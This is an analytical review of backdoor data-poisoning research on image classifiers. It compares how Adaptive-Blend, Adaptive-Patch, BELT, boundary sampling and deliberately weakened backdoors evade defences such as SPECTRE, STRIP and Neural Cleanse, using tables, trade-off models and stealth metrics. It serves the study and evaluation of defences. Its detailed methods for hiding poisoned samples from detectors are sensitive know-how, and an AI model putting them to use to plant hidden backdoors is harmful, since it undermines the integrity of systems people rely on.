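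*Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* (2022), a later benchmark by the same research group, limits the result further. It tested both attacks on ResNet-18, a larger network than ResNet-20. The table shows how much of the payload SPECTRE found.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|
| Blend | 100% | 98.7% |
| Adaptive-Blend | 90.2% | 0% |
| Adaptive-Patch | 77.8% | 0% |

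On CIFAR-10, SPECTRE found most of the payload samples in the larger network that it had missed on ResNet-20. One reason may be that it removed more images, discarding 2.0% of the clean data compared with 0.5% in the earlier experiment. But removing that many images at random from the target class would catch only about a fifth of the payload, so the poisoned samples must have left a signature in the larger network. On the traffic signs of GTSRB, SPECTRE caught nearly all of plain Blend's payload and none of the adaptive attacks' payload. Whether an attack escapes a particular defence therefore depends on the network and the dataset, neither of which a data-only attacker chooses.

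Qi and colleagues don't claim to have made payload samples indistinguishable from clean ones. A classifier given labels for the poisoned samples can still detect a difference, and *BaDExpert* (2023), a later detector of triggered inputs, reached an AUC above 0.99 against both attacks. The counter-example shows that poisoning doesn't always produce enough separation for these four defences to work. It leaves open whether poisoned data alone can remove the difference altogether.

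### The attacks' output entropy

The attacks target clustering defences, and evading those does not guarantee evading STRIP. STRIP detected almost all the triggered test images from Adaptive-Patch, the patch-based attack described in the first section.

Adaptive-Blend evades STRIP better than plain Blend does. While rejecting 10% of clean images, STRIP caught 7.4% of Adaptive-Blend's triggered test images and 14.3% of plain Blend's. Among the training images, it caught 0.7% of Adaptive-Blend's payload and 17.3% of plain Blend's. Qi and colleagues suggest that the weaker link between trigger and target label explains the lower detection rates.

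The strength of the test trigger may explain why the two attacks differ. If STRIP gives the input and the clean image equal weight, the overlay halves the trigger's opacity. Adaptive-Blend's trigger image drops from 20% to 10% opacity, below the 15% used in training with conflicting labels. Adaptive-Patch's two opaque patches drop to 50%, which is still at least as strong as any single patch in training, so they should still control the prediction.

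An attacker can make Adaptive-Patch harder to catch by using a weaker trigger at test time. With the two patches faded to 50% and 70% opacity, STRIP's detection rate fell to 35.0%, but the attack success rate also fell to 59.7%.

Conservatism samples don't fully explain Adaptive-Blend's result, because STRIP is weak against blended images even without them. *BaDExpert* reports an AUC of 0.471 for STRIP against plain Blend on CIFAR-10, slightly worse than guessing.

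The two-sided entropy check from the previous section might find some of the poisoned training images. In *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*, STRIP flagged about 10% of clean CIFAR-10 images but only 0.9% of Adaptive-Blend's poisoned samples and 0.5% of Adaptive-Patch's, so very low entropy is rarer among poisoned samples than clean ones. The rates alone don't show how many poisoned samples have unusually high entropy, since those samples could lie near the middle of the clean range.

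### Poisoning images near the decision boundary

Adaptive-Blend changes the labels and triggers but chooses its images at random. He, Xing and colleagues (2023), in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack via Confidence-driven Sampling*, argue that this random choice contributes to separation. They measured how far each image lay from the centre of its own class in a clean model, and how far the triggered version lay from the centre of the target class in the backdoored model. Images near the centre of their own class tended to end up further from the target class, and random selection picks many such images.

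Their method, confidence-driven boundary sampling, selects images that a clean model already finds hard to tell from the target class. The attacker trains a surrogate model, a stand-in for the victim's unknown one, and poisons the images for which

|p(correct class) − p(target class)| ≤ ε

With ε = 0.2 and "dog" as the target class, a cat image with probabilities of 50% for "cat" and 45% for "dog" qualifies, but one with 98% and 1% doesn't. The method needs no particular trigger and no conservatism samples, so an attacker can add it to existing attacks. But the attacker needs clean data to train the surrogate, and the weakest data-only attacker has none.

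He and colleagues support the method with a small theoretical model. Two classes form discs of radius r in a two-dimensional latent space, with the target class centred at zero, and the attacker poisons one point. With enough clean data, the squared Mahalanobis distance between the poisoned point x̃ and the target class approaches

4‖x̃‖²/r²

Mahalanobis distance measures how far a point lies from a group's centre relative to the group's spread. A poisoned point at a distance of 3r from the centre is 6 standard deviations away, and one at 1.5r is 3 away. Choosing an image closer to the target class therefore makes the poisoned point less of an outlier. In the model, the trigger shifts every image by the same amount, but a real network learns how to represent the trigger during training and may amplify it.

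The table shows the ASR on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 when the attacker poisoned 0.2% of the data, first at random and then near the boundary.

| Attack | No defence | After Spectral Signatures | After SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.9% → 93.6% | 0.5% → 20.2% | 0.9% → 19.6% |
| Blend | 89.7% → 86.5% | 43.7% → 55.7% | 9.2% → 24.2% |
| Adaptive-Blend | 76.5% → 73.6% | 62.0% → 70.1% | 69.0% → 70.3% |
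| Adaptive-Patch | 97.5% → 95.1% | 93.1% → 93.7% | 91.4% → 93.1% |

For the two conventional attacks, better image selection makes the backdoor harder to remove, but SPECTRE still stops most of it. Blend's ASR of 24.2% after SPECTRE is well below the 69.0% that Qi and colleagues reported for Adaptive-Blend. Selection seems to move payload samples closer to the target class without removing the reason they separate, since every triggered image still has the target label and the trigger alone predicts it.

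The results for the two adaptive attacks are harder to interpret. Several baseline figures, including Adaptive-Blend's 76.5%, 62.0% and 69.0%, are identical to those Qi and colleagues measured on ResNet-20. If these figures come from the earlier paper, the small gains may be due to the change of network rather than the choice of images.

The method still helped when the surrogate and the victim used different networks. When the attacker chose images with ResNet-18 and the victim trained VGG-16, Blend's ASR after SPECTRE rose from 8.7% to 18.6%. The method helped less when the attacker had few images to choose from. When the attacker had access to 1% of the training set and poisoned a tenth of those images with the BadNets trigger, the ASR after Spectral Signatures was 8.5%, compared with 0.6% for random selection.

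The images can also be too close to the boundary. In a test with 50 poisoned images, lowering ε to 0.1 reduced the ASR both with and without defences. The network can probably predict the target label of such images partly from their own features, so it learns less about the trigger.

### Making the backdoor respond only to the exact trigger

Correctly labelled trigger samples can also make a backdoor more selective about its trigger. Qiu, Sun and colleagues (2023) observe in *BELT* that a conventional backdoor responds to many approximate versions of its trigger, which Neural Cleanse and STRIP both exploit.

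In BELT, payload samples carry the complete trigger and the target label. An equal number of conservatism samples keep their correct label and carry the trigger with a random 20% masked. The network therefore learns to give the target label for the complete trigger and to ignore incomplete ones. In Adaptive-Blend, by contrast, payload and conservatism samples carry equally weak triggers, and the complete trigger appears only at test time.

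Qiu and colleagues measure the effect with a score they call exclusivity:

exclusivity = 1 − (largest change the trigger survives / largest possible change)^m

Here the exponent m grows with the size of the trigger. A score of 0% means the backdoor still works after the largest possible change to the trigger, and 100% means only the exact trigger works. An optimization procedure estimates the largest change at which the backdoor still works.

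On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, BELT raised the exclusivity of a BadNets patch from 0% to 84.6% using poisoned data alone. The attack success rate (ASR) stayed at almost 100%, and clean accuracy was 94.9%. For a blended-image trigger, exclusivity rose only from 1.0% to 16.2%, with an ASR of 98.5%.

The score makes the change look larger than it is. For the patch, the largest change that still activated the backdoor fell by about 14%, from 7.76 to 6.68, which the exponent turns into a rise of almost 85 percentage points. The backdoor also tolerates a fair amount of noise. When the researchers added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to the images, clean accuracy fell to 69.8%, but the ASR was still 90.5%.

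Even so, the narrower response was enough to weaken several defences against the patch trigger:

- Neural Cleanse's anomaly index stayed below its threshold of 2.
- MNTD, a classifier trained to recognize backdoored models from their outputs, fell from an AUC of 0.956 to 0.758.
- MOTH, which retrains a suspect model to push its classes further apart, left an ASR of 98.6%, compared with 32.5% for the ordinary patch.

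BELT also weakened the entropy signature. In a STRIP test with 1,000 triggered and 1,000 clean images, the entropies of the two groups overlapped substantially, whereas the ordinary patch left a clear gap. Qiu and colleagues attribute the overlap to STRIP's overlay, which distorts the trigger until it no longer activates the backdoor. The evidence is a comparison of histograms, which doesn't give a detection rate to compare with those for Adaptive-Blend.

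None of the seven defences in the paper looks for clusters in latent space, and there is little reason to expect BELT to defeat one that does. The network can tell payload samples from conservatism samples by whether the trigger is complete, so it can still learn a shortcut based on the trigger alone. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that, when the attacker controls only the data, the internal activations of poisoned samples may remain outliers that a defender can remove. To fix this, they add a training loss that pulls each payload sample's features towards the centre of the target class, but this requires the attacker to control training.

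## Whether removing the signature costs attack success

Adaptive-Blend escaped all four clustering defences on CIFAR-10, but it had the lowest attack success rate (ASR) of the eight attacks that Qi and colleagues compared. Its ASR was 76.5%, compared with 89.0% for the plain blended picture. Yet Peng and colleagues and Li and colleagues both lowered their backdoors' confidence with almost no loss of ASR. These results seem to conflict on whether an attacker must give up reliability to hide.

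### Why a cost is expected

A simple model shows where a cost could come from. Let m be the target class's average lead over its strongest rival on triggered inputs, measured in the network's scores, and let σ be the amount by which this lead varies from input to input. The attack succeeds whenever the lead is positive. If the lead follows a normal distribution,

ASR = Φ(m/σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a normally distributed value lies less than z standard deviations above its mean.

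STRIP overlays the input with other images, which makes the scores more erratic. Suppose the overlay triples σ and leaves m unchanged.

| Average lead | ASR | Target class still first under the overlay |
|---|---|---|
| 3σ | 99.9% | 84% |
| 1σ | 84% | 63% |

A large lead both makes the trigger reliable and keeps the prediction stable under the overlay. Cutting the lead from three units to one brings the overlaid predictions closer to 50/50 but lowers the attack success rate by 16 percentage points.

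In an experiment resembling this calculation, Qi and colleagues took a model backdoored with Adaptive-Patch and changed only the trigger used at test time. STRIP's threshold rejected 10% of clean images throughout.

| Trigger at test time | ASR | Triggered inputs caught by STRIP |
|---|---|---|
| Two opaque patches | 97.5% | 99.0% |
| A different pair of patches | 86.5% | 70.0% |
| The first pair, faded to 50% and 70% opacity | 59.7% | 35.0% |
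| A single patch | 25.6% | 5.3% |

The model describes only the inputs that the attacker submits at test time. Clustering defences examine training samples, which can carry a weaker trigger, and Adaptive-Patch exploits this difference. With the same patches, adding conservatism samples hid the payload from SPECTRE and lowered ASR by only 1.2 points. The strong trigger used at test time restores the lead, but STRIP can then detect it.

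The other limit is that ASR depends on the ratio m/σ, while the confidence of a single prediction depends on m itself. An attacker who could shrink m and σ by the same factor would make the model less certain without changing the ASR.

### The price of conservatism samples

To measure the trade-off for clustering defences, Qi and colleagues kept Adaptive-Blend's 150 payload samples and varied the number of conservatism samples.

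| Conservatism samples | ASR without a defence | Payload removed by SPECTRE | ASR after SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.0% | 67.3% | 9.1% |
| 50 | 86.5% | 45.3% | 29.2% |
| 100 | 83.9% | 37.1% | 37.9% |
| 150 | 76.5% | 6.9% | 69.0% |
| 200 | 74.1% | 0.0% | 78.2% |
| 250 | 70.4% | 0.0% | 68.5% |
| 300 | 65.6% | 0.0% | 57.9% |
| 350 | 60.9% | 0.0% | 68.7% |
| 400 | 58.0% | 0.0% | 64.0% |
| 450 | 56.5% | 0.0% | 62.8% |

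With 200 conservatism samples, the attacker loses 14.9 points of ASR against a victim who has no defence and gains 69.1 points against one who runs SPECTRE. On these figures, the samples help the attacker on average if the chance that the victim runs SPECTRE is above roughly 18%. Adding more than 200 samples doesn't help, because SPECTRE already finds none of the payload and the ASR without a defence keeps falling.

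The peak of 78.2% is weak evidence for an optimum at exactly 200. It is higher than the 74.1% measured before the defence, but SPECTRE removed no payload samples, and discarding 0.5% of the clean data is unlikely to strengthen a backdoor. In the six rows where SPECTRE found nothing, the two ASR columns should be about equal, but they differ by 2 to 8 points. The difference is probably due to variation between training runs, even though each figure is an average of three. The data better support a plateau somewhere around 60% to 75%.

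The loss in attack success also depends on how much poisoned data the attacker can add. The next table gives the ASR without a defence, with SPECTRE's removal rate in brackets. In the table, Adaptive-Blend uses one conservatism sample for each payload sample, and Adaptive-Patch uses two.

| Payload samples | Blend | Adaptive-Blend | Adaptive-Patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 69.7% (84.0%) | 18.1% (2.0%) | 75.1% (6.0%) |
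| 100 | 81.4% (97.0%) | 58.2% (0.0%) | 83.0% (0.0%) |
| 150 | 89.0% (96.4%) | 76.5% (6.9%) | 97.5% (0.0%) |

For the blended picture, hiding lowers ASR by 52 points with 50 payload samples, 23 with 100 and 12.5 with 150. This loss shrinks as poison is added, but when Qi and colleagues raised the number of payload samples towards 1,000, with conservatism samples in proportion, the defences began to detect the poison. They reason that a pattern on so many images becomes statistically prominent, so the network learns a strong response to it despite the contradictory labels. SPECTRE's removal rate for Adaptive-Blend stayed below 30% up to about 200 payload samples, or 0.4% of the training set, so the range in which the attack both works and stays hidden is fairly narrow.

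Even within that range, the loss in attack success varies with the dataset. On GTSRB, a traffic-sign dataset, Adaptive-Blend's attack success rate was 82.2%, only 4 points below plain Blend's, but on Imagenette it was 32 points below. Adaptive-Patch lost almost nothing on CIFAR-10 but reached 63.1% on GTSRB, compared with 99.5% for an ordinary patch attack. Qi and colleagues attribute this to GTSRB's larger number of classes, for which they had already tried to compensate by raising Adaptive-Patch's payload to 0.5% of the data.

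### A replication on four datasets

Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) repeated both attacks in *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, a broader study of how visible backdoors are. They used the official code for both and trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (100 classes), Tiny ImageNet (200 classes) and Imagenette (ten classes). The table shows the ASR without a defence.

| Attack | Poison rate | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | Imagenette |
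|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blend | 0.3% | 94.8% | 88.6% | 84.2% | 73.5% |
| Adaptive-Blend | 0.3% | 87.9% | 82.0% | 81.6% | 54.4% |
| BadNets | 0.3% | 100% | 99.8% | 94.0% | 86.7% |
| Adaptive-Patch | 0.3% | 92.2% | 3.0% | 0.3% | 0.6% |
| Blend | 5% | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.4% | 98.9% |
| Adaptive-Blend | 5% | 53.9% | 90.6% | 96.4% | 94.9% |
| BadNets | 5% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Adaptive-Patch | 5% | 30.1% | 66.7% | 41.6% | 20.2% |

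At the lower poison rate, Adaptive-Blend remains fairly effective. Its attack success is 3 to 7 points lower than plain Blend's on three datasets and 19 points lower on Imagenette.

Adaptive-Patch worked only on CIFAR-10. On Imagenette, its ASR was 0.6%. A clean model misclassifies about 12% of Imagenette images, so any one wrong class should receive about 1.4% of the images from other classes by mistake. The ASR was below that rate, which suggests that the network never learned the backdoor. This is consistent with Qi and colleagues' finding that the attack needed fully opaque training patches and a payload of 1% on the same dataset, since the training patches in the replication remained faint.

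Raising the poisoning rate seventeenfold, to 5%, made both attacks stronger on three datasets but, oddly, much weaker on CIFAR-10, where Adaptive-Patch's success rate fell from 92.2% to 30.1%. Tajalli and colleagues trained each configuration only once, but chance is unlikely to explain the drop, because Adaptive-Patch also performed poorly on CIFAR-10 with two other architectures (28.7% and 23.4%).

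The training labels may explain the drop. In Adaptive-Patch's standard design, about a third of the triggered training images have the target label, and in Adaptive-Blend about half do. Given thousands of examples, the network may learn to detect even a faint trigger so well that a stronger one makes no difference at test time. The success rate would then depend on the share of triggered images with the target label, and 30.1% and 53.9% are close to a third and a half. The match is loose, since ASR measures how often the target class is the top prediction, not its average probability. This explanation also doesn't account for Adaptive-Blend's success rates above 90% on the other datasets.

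The two studies may also count poison differently. Qi and colleagues count only payload samples in the poison rate and add conservatism samples on top. The main text of *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* does not specify whether its poison rate includes conservatism samples. On CIFAR-10, 0.3% is 150 images. If those include the conservatism samples, Adaptive-Blend had about 75 payload samples and Adaptive-Patch about 50.

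The success rates point to the payload-only reading. With 50 to 100 payload samples, Adaptive-Blend reached only 18.1% to 58.2% in the original study, far below the replication's 87.9%. However, the replication used ResNet-18, which is larger than the original ResNet-20 and may learn a trigger from fewer examples. The ambiguity matters less at 5%, where Adaptive-Patch had either about 830 or 2,500 payload samples, both near or above the level at which Qi and colleagues found that the attacks are no longer hidden.

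The exact figures also need some caution. Tajalli and colleagues retrained four of their attacks on CIFAR-10 with different random seeds. The ASR of BadNets and Blend changed by less than half a percentage point, but the ASR of an image-warping attack ranged from 63.6% to 99.8%. They did not run this check on the two adaptive attacks, whose weak triggers and conflicting labels may make them similarly unstable.

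### Backdoors that are weak on purpose

Riaz and Yu deliberately aim for a low ASR. Their attacker controls training and supplies the finished model. The attacker retrains the backdoored model on correctly labelled triggered images, measures the ASR after each pass over the data, and stops once it falls into a chosen range. This hardly changes clean accuracy.

All four defences tested detected the ordinary patch and blended-picture backdoors but passed the weakened ones as clean. Two of them score the whole model. FreeEagle looks for a class that the network's internal layers are abnormally biased toward, and flags CIFAR-10 models that score above 1. DeBackdoor searches for a working trigger and scores the best one with a smoothed version of the ASR.

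| Defence and dataset | Clean model | Ordinary backdoor | Low-ASR backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreeEagle, CIFAR-10 | – | 2.511 | 0.219 |
| DeBackdoor, CIFAR-10 | 0.11 | 0.91 | 0.16 |
| DeBackdoor, GTSRB | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.15 |
| DeBackdoor, MNIST | 0.32 | 1.00 | 0.48 |

DeBackdoor's score was almost bound to drop, because the defence measures how often a trigger works and the attacker has made the trigger work less often. FreeEagle's result is more informative because it concerns the network's internal layers.

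STRIP could no longer separate triggered inputs from clean ones either. The entropies of triggered inputs had bunched near zero in the ordinary backdoored model, but after the retraining they overlapped with those of clean inputs. Riaz and Yu also disturbed triggered inputs with increasing strength and found that the weakened trigger stopped working at a much lower strength than the original, as the margin model predicts for a small lead.

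It is unclear how weak these backdoors are. The definition requires only that the ASR be above zero and below a preset threshold, whose value the paper doesn't give. A clean model can satisfy this condition. If a CIFAR-10 classifier is right 95% of the time and spreads its errors evenly, it assigns about 0.6% of images from the other nine classes to the target class. The definition therefore doesn't distinguish a weakened backdoor from one that the retraining has erased. This distinction matters in one of the patch experiments on CIFAR-10, where the target class had the highest DeBackdoor score of the ten classes (0.92) before the retraining and the lowest (0.15) afterwards.

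The claim that some of the backdoor remains is based on other evidence. Maps of which pixels influence the prediction still showed a faint response to the trigger, and the trigger still had some effect near its original position. Riaz and Yu also argue that such a backdoor is useful because an attacker who keeps a copy of the model can search for a single input that works, while a defender needs consistent evidence from many inputs. When the trigger alone failed, searching for small additional changes to the image reached the target class in about two steps on average, compared with about 30 steps when starting from an ordinary image on a clean model.

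The search also succeeded on the clean model, so anyone able to run it can fool a model that has no backdoor. The backdoor therefore saves effort but adds no new ability. The comparison also changes both the model and the presence of the trigger. Running the search on triggered images in a clean model would show how much of the saving comes from the backdoor.

Riaz and Yu offer a partial answer by applying a simple filter that blurs the image and reduces its colour depth. The filter undid 80% of the attacks on clean models but only 0.05% of the backdoor attacks, so the backdoor seems to make attacks more robust as well as faster. They don't report separate results for inputs that needed the extra search, which may be more fragile.

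How much a low attack success rate hurts an attacker depends on the setting. An attacker who submits files to a classifier can try many versions in private and send only the one that works. But a sticker used as a trigger on a road sign has to work nearly every time, because the attacker can't choose the angle, distance or light in which a car's camera will capture it.

### Why soft labels seem to cost almost nothing

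Attack success fell much less in the two studies of label smoothing. Peng and colleagues compared their partly relabelled attack with an ordinary one on four datasets with three kinds of trigger. The largest drop in ASR was 5.6 points, for the wave pattern on CIFAR-10, and in ten of the twelve comparisons the drop was at most 1.2 points. In Li and colleagues' study, ASR fell by at most 0.6 points in each of six attacks.

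| Attack | Triggered share of training data | Trigger at test time | Attacker controls | Loss of ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive-Blend, CIFAR-10 | 0.6% | stronger than in training | data | 12.5 points |
| Adaptive-Patch, CIFAR-10 | 0.9% | stronger than in training | data | 1.2 points |
| Peng and colleagues | 4% | four triggers at once | data | up to 5.6 points |
| Li and colleagues | 5% to 50% | same as in training | training | up to 0.6 points |

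The soft-label attacks use far more poison. Both adaptive attacks lost ASR when they had fewer payload samples, so the difference in the amount of poison probably explains part of the difference in how much ASR the attacks lose. Peng and colleagues gave the ordinary attack the same 4% poisoning rate, so their comparison is fair, but it doesn't show what would happen at 0.6%.

They also use several triggers at once. In the margin model, each extra trigger adds to the lead, much as the stronger picture Adaptive-Blend uses at test time does. Each one should also bring back some of STRIP's signal, so their STRIP result may depend on how many triggers the test used, which they don't state.

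Li and colleagues use neither stacking nor a stronger test trigger, so their result is harder to reconcile with the idea that removing the signature must lower attack success. In their CIFAR-10 attack with a randomly placed patch, the label gives the target class a score only one unit above every other class, yet the ASR was 99.9%. Under the margin model, an ASR that high requires a lead of about 3.1σ, so σ is at most about a third of a unit.

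The labels can explain why the variation is so small. Every triggered image in this attack has the same soft label, and with 10% of the training data to learn from, the network can match it closely on almost any image. Conservatism samples, by contrast, give similar triggered images contradictory labels, which lowers the average lead and probably makes it less predictable. Identical soft labels are therefore the model's exception, in which m and σ shrink together and the prediction is uncertain but dependable.

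Controlling the training helps here mainly because the attacker can then be sure that it accepts soft labels and that nobody will object when a tenth of the images carry a trigger. An attacker who can only supply data cannot be sure of either. The soft labels themselves hardly hindered Li and colleagues, whose backdoor converged slightly more slowly than an ordinary one but needed no more passes over the data.

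Their experiments also concern a different signature, because they tested defences that reconstruct the trigger, not STRIP or a clustering method. The 0.6-point loss therefore comes from evading reconstruction, and evading the other defences could cause a larger loss.

### Scoring detection on successful inputs

When an attack has a low success rate, the usual detection rate can understate how well a defence works. If the model still assigns a triggered input to its correct class, the attack has failed, and the input will tend to look clean because the trigger has had little effect. Letting that input through does no harm, but the detection rate counts it as a miss.

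Suppose an attacker submits 1,000 triggered inputs to a backdoor with an ASR of 20%. The defence flags 95% of the 200 that succeed and 1% of the 800 that fail, so it misses only ten successful inputs. But it flags just 190 + 8 = 198 of the 1,000 triggered inputs, and this detection rate of 19.8% makes it look nearly useless.

Researchers can avoid this by also reporting detection among the inputs that the model assigned to the target class. Gao and colleagues did part of this in the original STRIP paper by checking whether the triggered CIFAR-10 images that passed their test had fooled the model. Qi and colleagues, Peng and colleagues, and Riaz and Yu don't state that they restricted their STRIP results to successful inputs. The omission matters most for Riaz and Yu, whose attacker would submit only inputs that work.

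Tajalli and colleagues checked whether their conclusions held after dropping every configuration with an ASR below a threshold of 60% or 80%. Adaptive-Patch still left the smallest trace in latent space, but only two of its eight configurations passed the 60% threshold and one passed the 80% threshold. Because this filter removes whole configurations, it does not separate successful inputs from failed ones within a configuration. They recommend that papers report ASR and evidence of stealth together.

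For Adaptive-Patch, the published figures put limits on the missing number, which is STRIP's detection rate among successful inputs. This rate is highest if every flagged input succeeded, in which case it equals the overall detection rate divided by the ASR. It is lowest if STRIP flagged as many failed inputs as possible. The same reasoning gives limits for the share of all triggered inputs that succeed and pass the filter.

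| ASR | Caught by STRIP, all triggered inputs | Caught, successful inputs only | Successful and not caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97.5% | 99.0% | at least 99% | at most 1% |
| 86.5% | 70.0% | 65% to 81% | 17% to 30% |
| 59.7% | 35.0% | at most 59% | 25% to 60% |
| 25.6% | 5.3% | at most 21% | 20% to 26% |

Even on the assumption most favourable to STRIP, its detection rate for successful inputs falls from 99% to 21% as the trigger gets weaker, so failed inputs explain only part of the lost signal. The last column also shows that the trigger with the highest ASR was the worst choice against this defence. The faded pair probably did best, because the single patch rarely worked.

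Riaz and Yu report neither an ASR nor a detection rate for STRIP, so the same calculation isn't possible for their results. If the ASR was low, most of the triggered inputs in their entropy plots had failed, and those inputs would overlap with clean ones even if the successful inputs didn't. The margin model suggests that the successful inputs would also be harder to detect. If the target class trails its rival by one unit on average, the ASR is 16%. The inputs that succeed do so by about half a unit on average, and the target class stays first in about 57% of their overlaid copies, compared with 84% for the strong backdoor with a lead of three units.

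## Whether the signature disappears or moves elsewhere

Four clustering defences missed most of Adaptive-Blend's payload samples in ResNet-20. Either those samples no longer differed from clean ones, or they differed in ways the defences don't measure. A better detector could help only in the second case.

### A classifier that knows which samples are poisoned

Qi and colleagues tested their own attacks, Adaptive-Blend and Adaptive-Patch, by labeling each latent representation as poisoned or clean and fitting a linear support vector machine (SVM), which looks for the flat boundary that best separates two groups. They plotted each sample's distance from that boundary. Poisoned and clean samples lay much closer together than they did for conventional attacks, but the two groups still didn't coincide.

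The plots may overstate the difference, because an SVM finds some separation in the samples it was fitted to even when the groups are the same. If 150 payload samples and 5,000 clean ones came from a single normal distribution in 64 dimensions, with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, their averages would still lie about 0.66 apart by chance. SPECTRE found 90.2% of Adaptive-Blend's payload samples on the larger ResNet-18, which is firmer evidence that a difference can survive.

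A defender can't run the SVM test because it requires the labels that the defender is trying to find. Without them, even a substantial difference can be hard to locate. If the payload samples lay 1.5 standard deviations from the clean ones in one direction, someone who knew that direction could rank the samples along it, and a random payload sample would rank above a random clean one 86% of the time. A clustering defence has to find the direction from unlabelled data. The 150 payload samples would raise the variance along it by only about 6%, while in 64 dimensions, sampling noise alone gives some direction a variance about 24% above average. The direction of greatest variance would therefore probably be unrelated to the poison.

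### Ten attacks measured in three spaces

Tajalli and colleagues looked for traces outside latent space as well. They argue that no finite set of tests can measure stealthiness itself, so they measured what they call footprints, which are observable differences between clean and backdoored behaviour. They did this in three places:

- **Input space.** These metrics measure how much the trigger changes the image, either pixel by pixel or in how similar the two versions look.
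- **Latent space**, which they call feature space. The metrics include the silhouette score and DSWD, which measures how far triggered inputs shift along directions that matter to the classifier.
- **Parameter space.** These metrics test whether the backdoor depends on a few channels, the separate feature detectors within a convolutional layer. UCLC estimates how strongly a channel can amplify a change in its input, and TAC measures how much the trigger changes a channel's output. TUP, a new metric, multiplies a channel's UCLC by its response to the trigger relative to the response in a clean model.

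The main comparison used ResNet-18 and covered 76 combinations of attack, dataset and poison rate. The table shows the average rank of each attack's footprint among the combinations on the same dataset, from 0 (smallest) to 1 (largest).

| Attack | Trigger | Attacker controls | Input | Latent | Parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | patch | data | 0.37 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Blend | blended picture | data | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
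| Adaptive-Patch | several patches | data | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.52 |
| Adaptive-Blend | blended picture | data | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| Narcissus | optimized pattern | data | 0.89 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Grond | optimized pattern | training | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| WaNet | warping | training | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| BppAttack | reduced colour depth | training | 0.15 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| DFST | style filter | training | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.52 |
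| DFBA | patch | finished model | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.91 |

The adaptive attacks leave a small footprint in latent space but an ordinary one in the other two spaces. No attack has the smallest footprint in all three. Grond comes closest to having a small footprint in every space, but it still ranks at 0.42 in input space.

These averages don't show that hiding in latent space moved the signature elsewhere. Adaptive-Blend's parameter footprint is slightly smaller than plain Blend's, and its input footprint is only slightly larger, so most of what remains visible was already present in plain Blend, which doesn't try to hide.

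Adaptive-Patch offers better evidence of a shift, though from training to test time. On CIFAR-10, the BadNets patch changes an image by an average Euclidean distance of 2.84 in pixel values. Adaptive-Patch changes its training images by only 2.06 but its test images by 6.77. This makes the poisoned training set harder to spot and the inputs that activate the backdoor easier, which fits STRIP's success in detecting those inputs.

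### A class-specific index of overlap

The silhouette score treats all payload samples as one group, and this can mislead. If triggered cars and triggered ships form two clumps on opposite sides of the target class, the average distance within the payload group is large. The score then drops, although neither clump overlaps with the clean samples. Tajalli and colleagues therefore propose a class-specific Davies–Bouldin index (CDBI), which compares each source class with the target class separately and averages the results:

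CDBI = average over source classes of (S_target + S_source) / M

Here S is a group's average distance from its own centre, and M is the distance between the two centres. If both groups have a spread of 2 and their centres lie 8 apart, the index is 0.5. If the centres lie 1 apart, it is 4. A higher value means the groups overlap more and the attack is harder to detect.

On CIFAR-10 with a 0.3% poisoning rate, the index was 0.63 for BadNets and 0.80 for Blend, compared with 3.42 for Adaptive-Patch and 5.19 for Adaptive-Blend. The index and the silhouette score usually rank attacks in a similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.89.

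However, Tajalli and colleagues computed both on a two-dimensional map of the latent space drawn with t-SNE, which doesn't preserve distances. When they recomputed the index in the original 512 dimensions, its ranking of attacks on CIFAR-10 correlated only moderately (0.52) with the ranking from the maps. Some of the overlap may therefore be an artifact of t-SNE.

The adaptive attacks appear less effective at hiding their signature when measured by DSWD than by the other two metrics. At the same poison rate on CIFAR-10, DSWD was 2.10 for Adaptive-Blend and 2.08 for plain Blend, so by this measure the adaptive version did not hide the signature any better. This is probably because DSWD uses test images with the full trigger, while the other two metrics use training samples with the weakened one.

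### Why a failed backdoor looks stealthy

If a network never learns to respond to the trigger, triggered inputs leave almost no trace inside it. With 5% poison, BppAttack on Imagenette worked on 73.6% of images, and its DSWD was 1.34 and its TAC 59.2. With 0.3% poison, only 1% of triggered images reached the target class, and the two metrics fell to 0.04 and 0.39. Judged by these metrics alone, the failed attack would rank among the stealthiest in the study. CDBI can also make a failed attack look stealthy.

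Adaptive-Patch failed in most configurations, so its low average score in latent space partly reflects those failures. Tajalli and colleagues therefore retrained the one configuration that had worked well, CIFAR-10 with 0.3% poison, 14 more times with different random seeds and target classes. The attack success rate was at least 80% in 13 of the 15 runs and never fell below 71.5%, so the attack is fairly stable in this configuration. Its silhouette score stayed between 0.02 and 0.20, while the lowest score among 28 models backdoored with four other attacks was 0.37.

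That comparison somewhat favours Adaptive-Patch, because the 28 models had 5% poison and less poison usually lowers the score. But plain Blend at 0.3% scored 0.28, above the whole Adaptive-Patch range. Adaptive-Patch's low scores on this metric therefore don't seem to come only from using less poison, although its DSWD values overlapped with those of the other attacks.

### How far the metrics and defences agree

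Tajalli and colleagues computed rank correlations between the metrics to find out whether they all measure one underlying property. A correlation of 1 means that two metrics rank the attacks identically, and 0 means that the rankings are unrelated.

| Metrics compared | Average correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Input with input | 0.66 | 0.43 to 0.80 |
| Latent with latent | 0.57 | 0.42 to 0.65 |
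| Parameter with parameter | 0.27 | −0.04 to 0.52 |
| Input with latent | −0.11 | −0.41 to 0.24 |
| Input with parameter | −0.24 | −0.41 to 0.07 |
| Latent with parameter | 0.35 | 0.20 to 0.49 |

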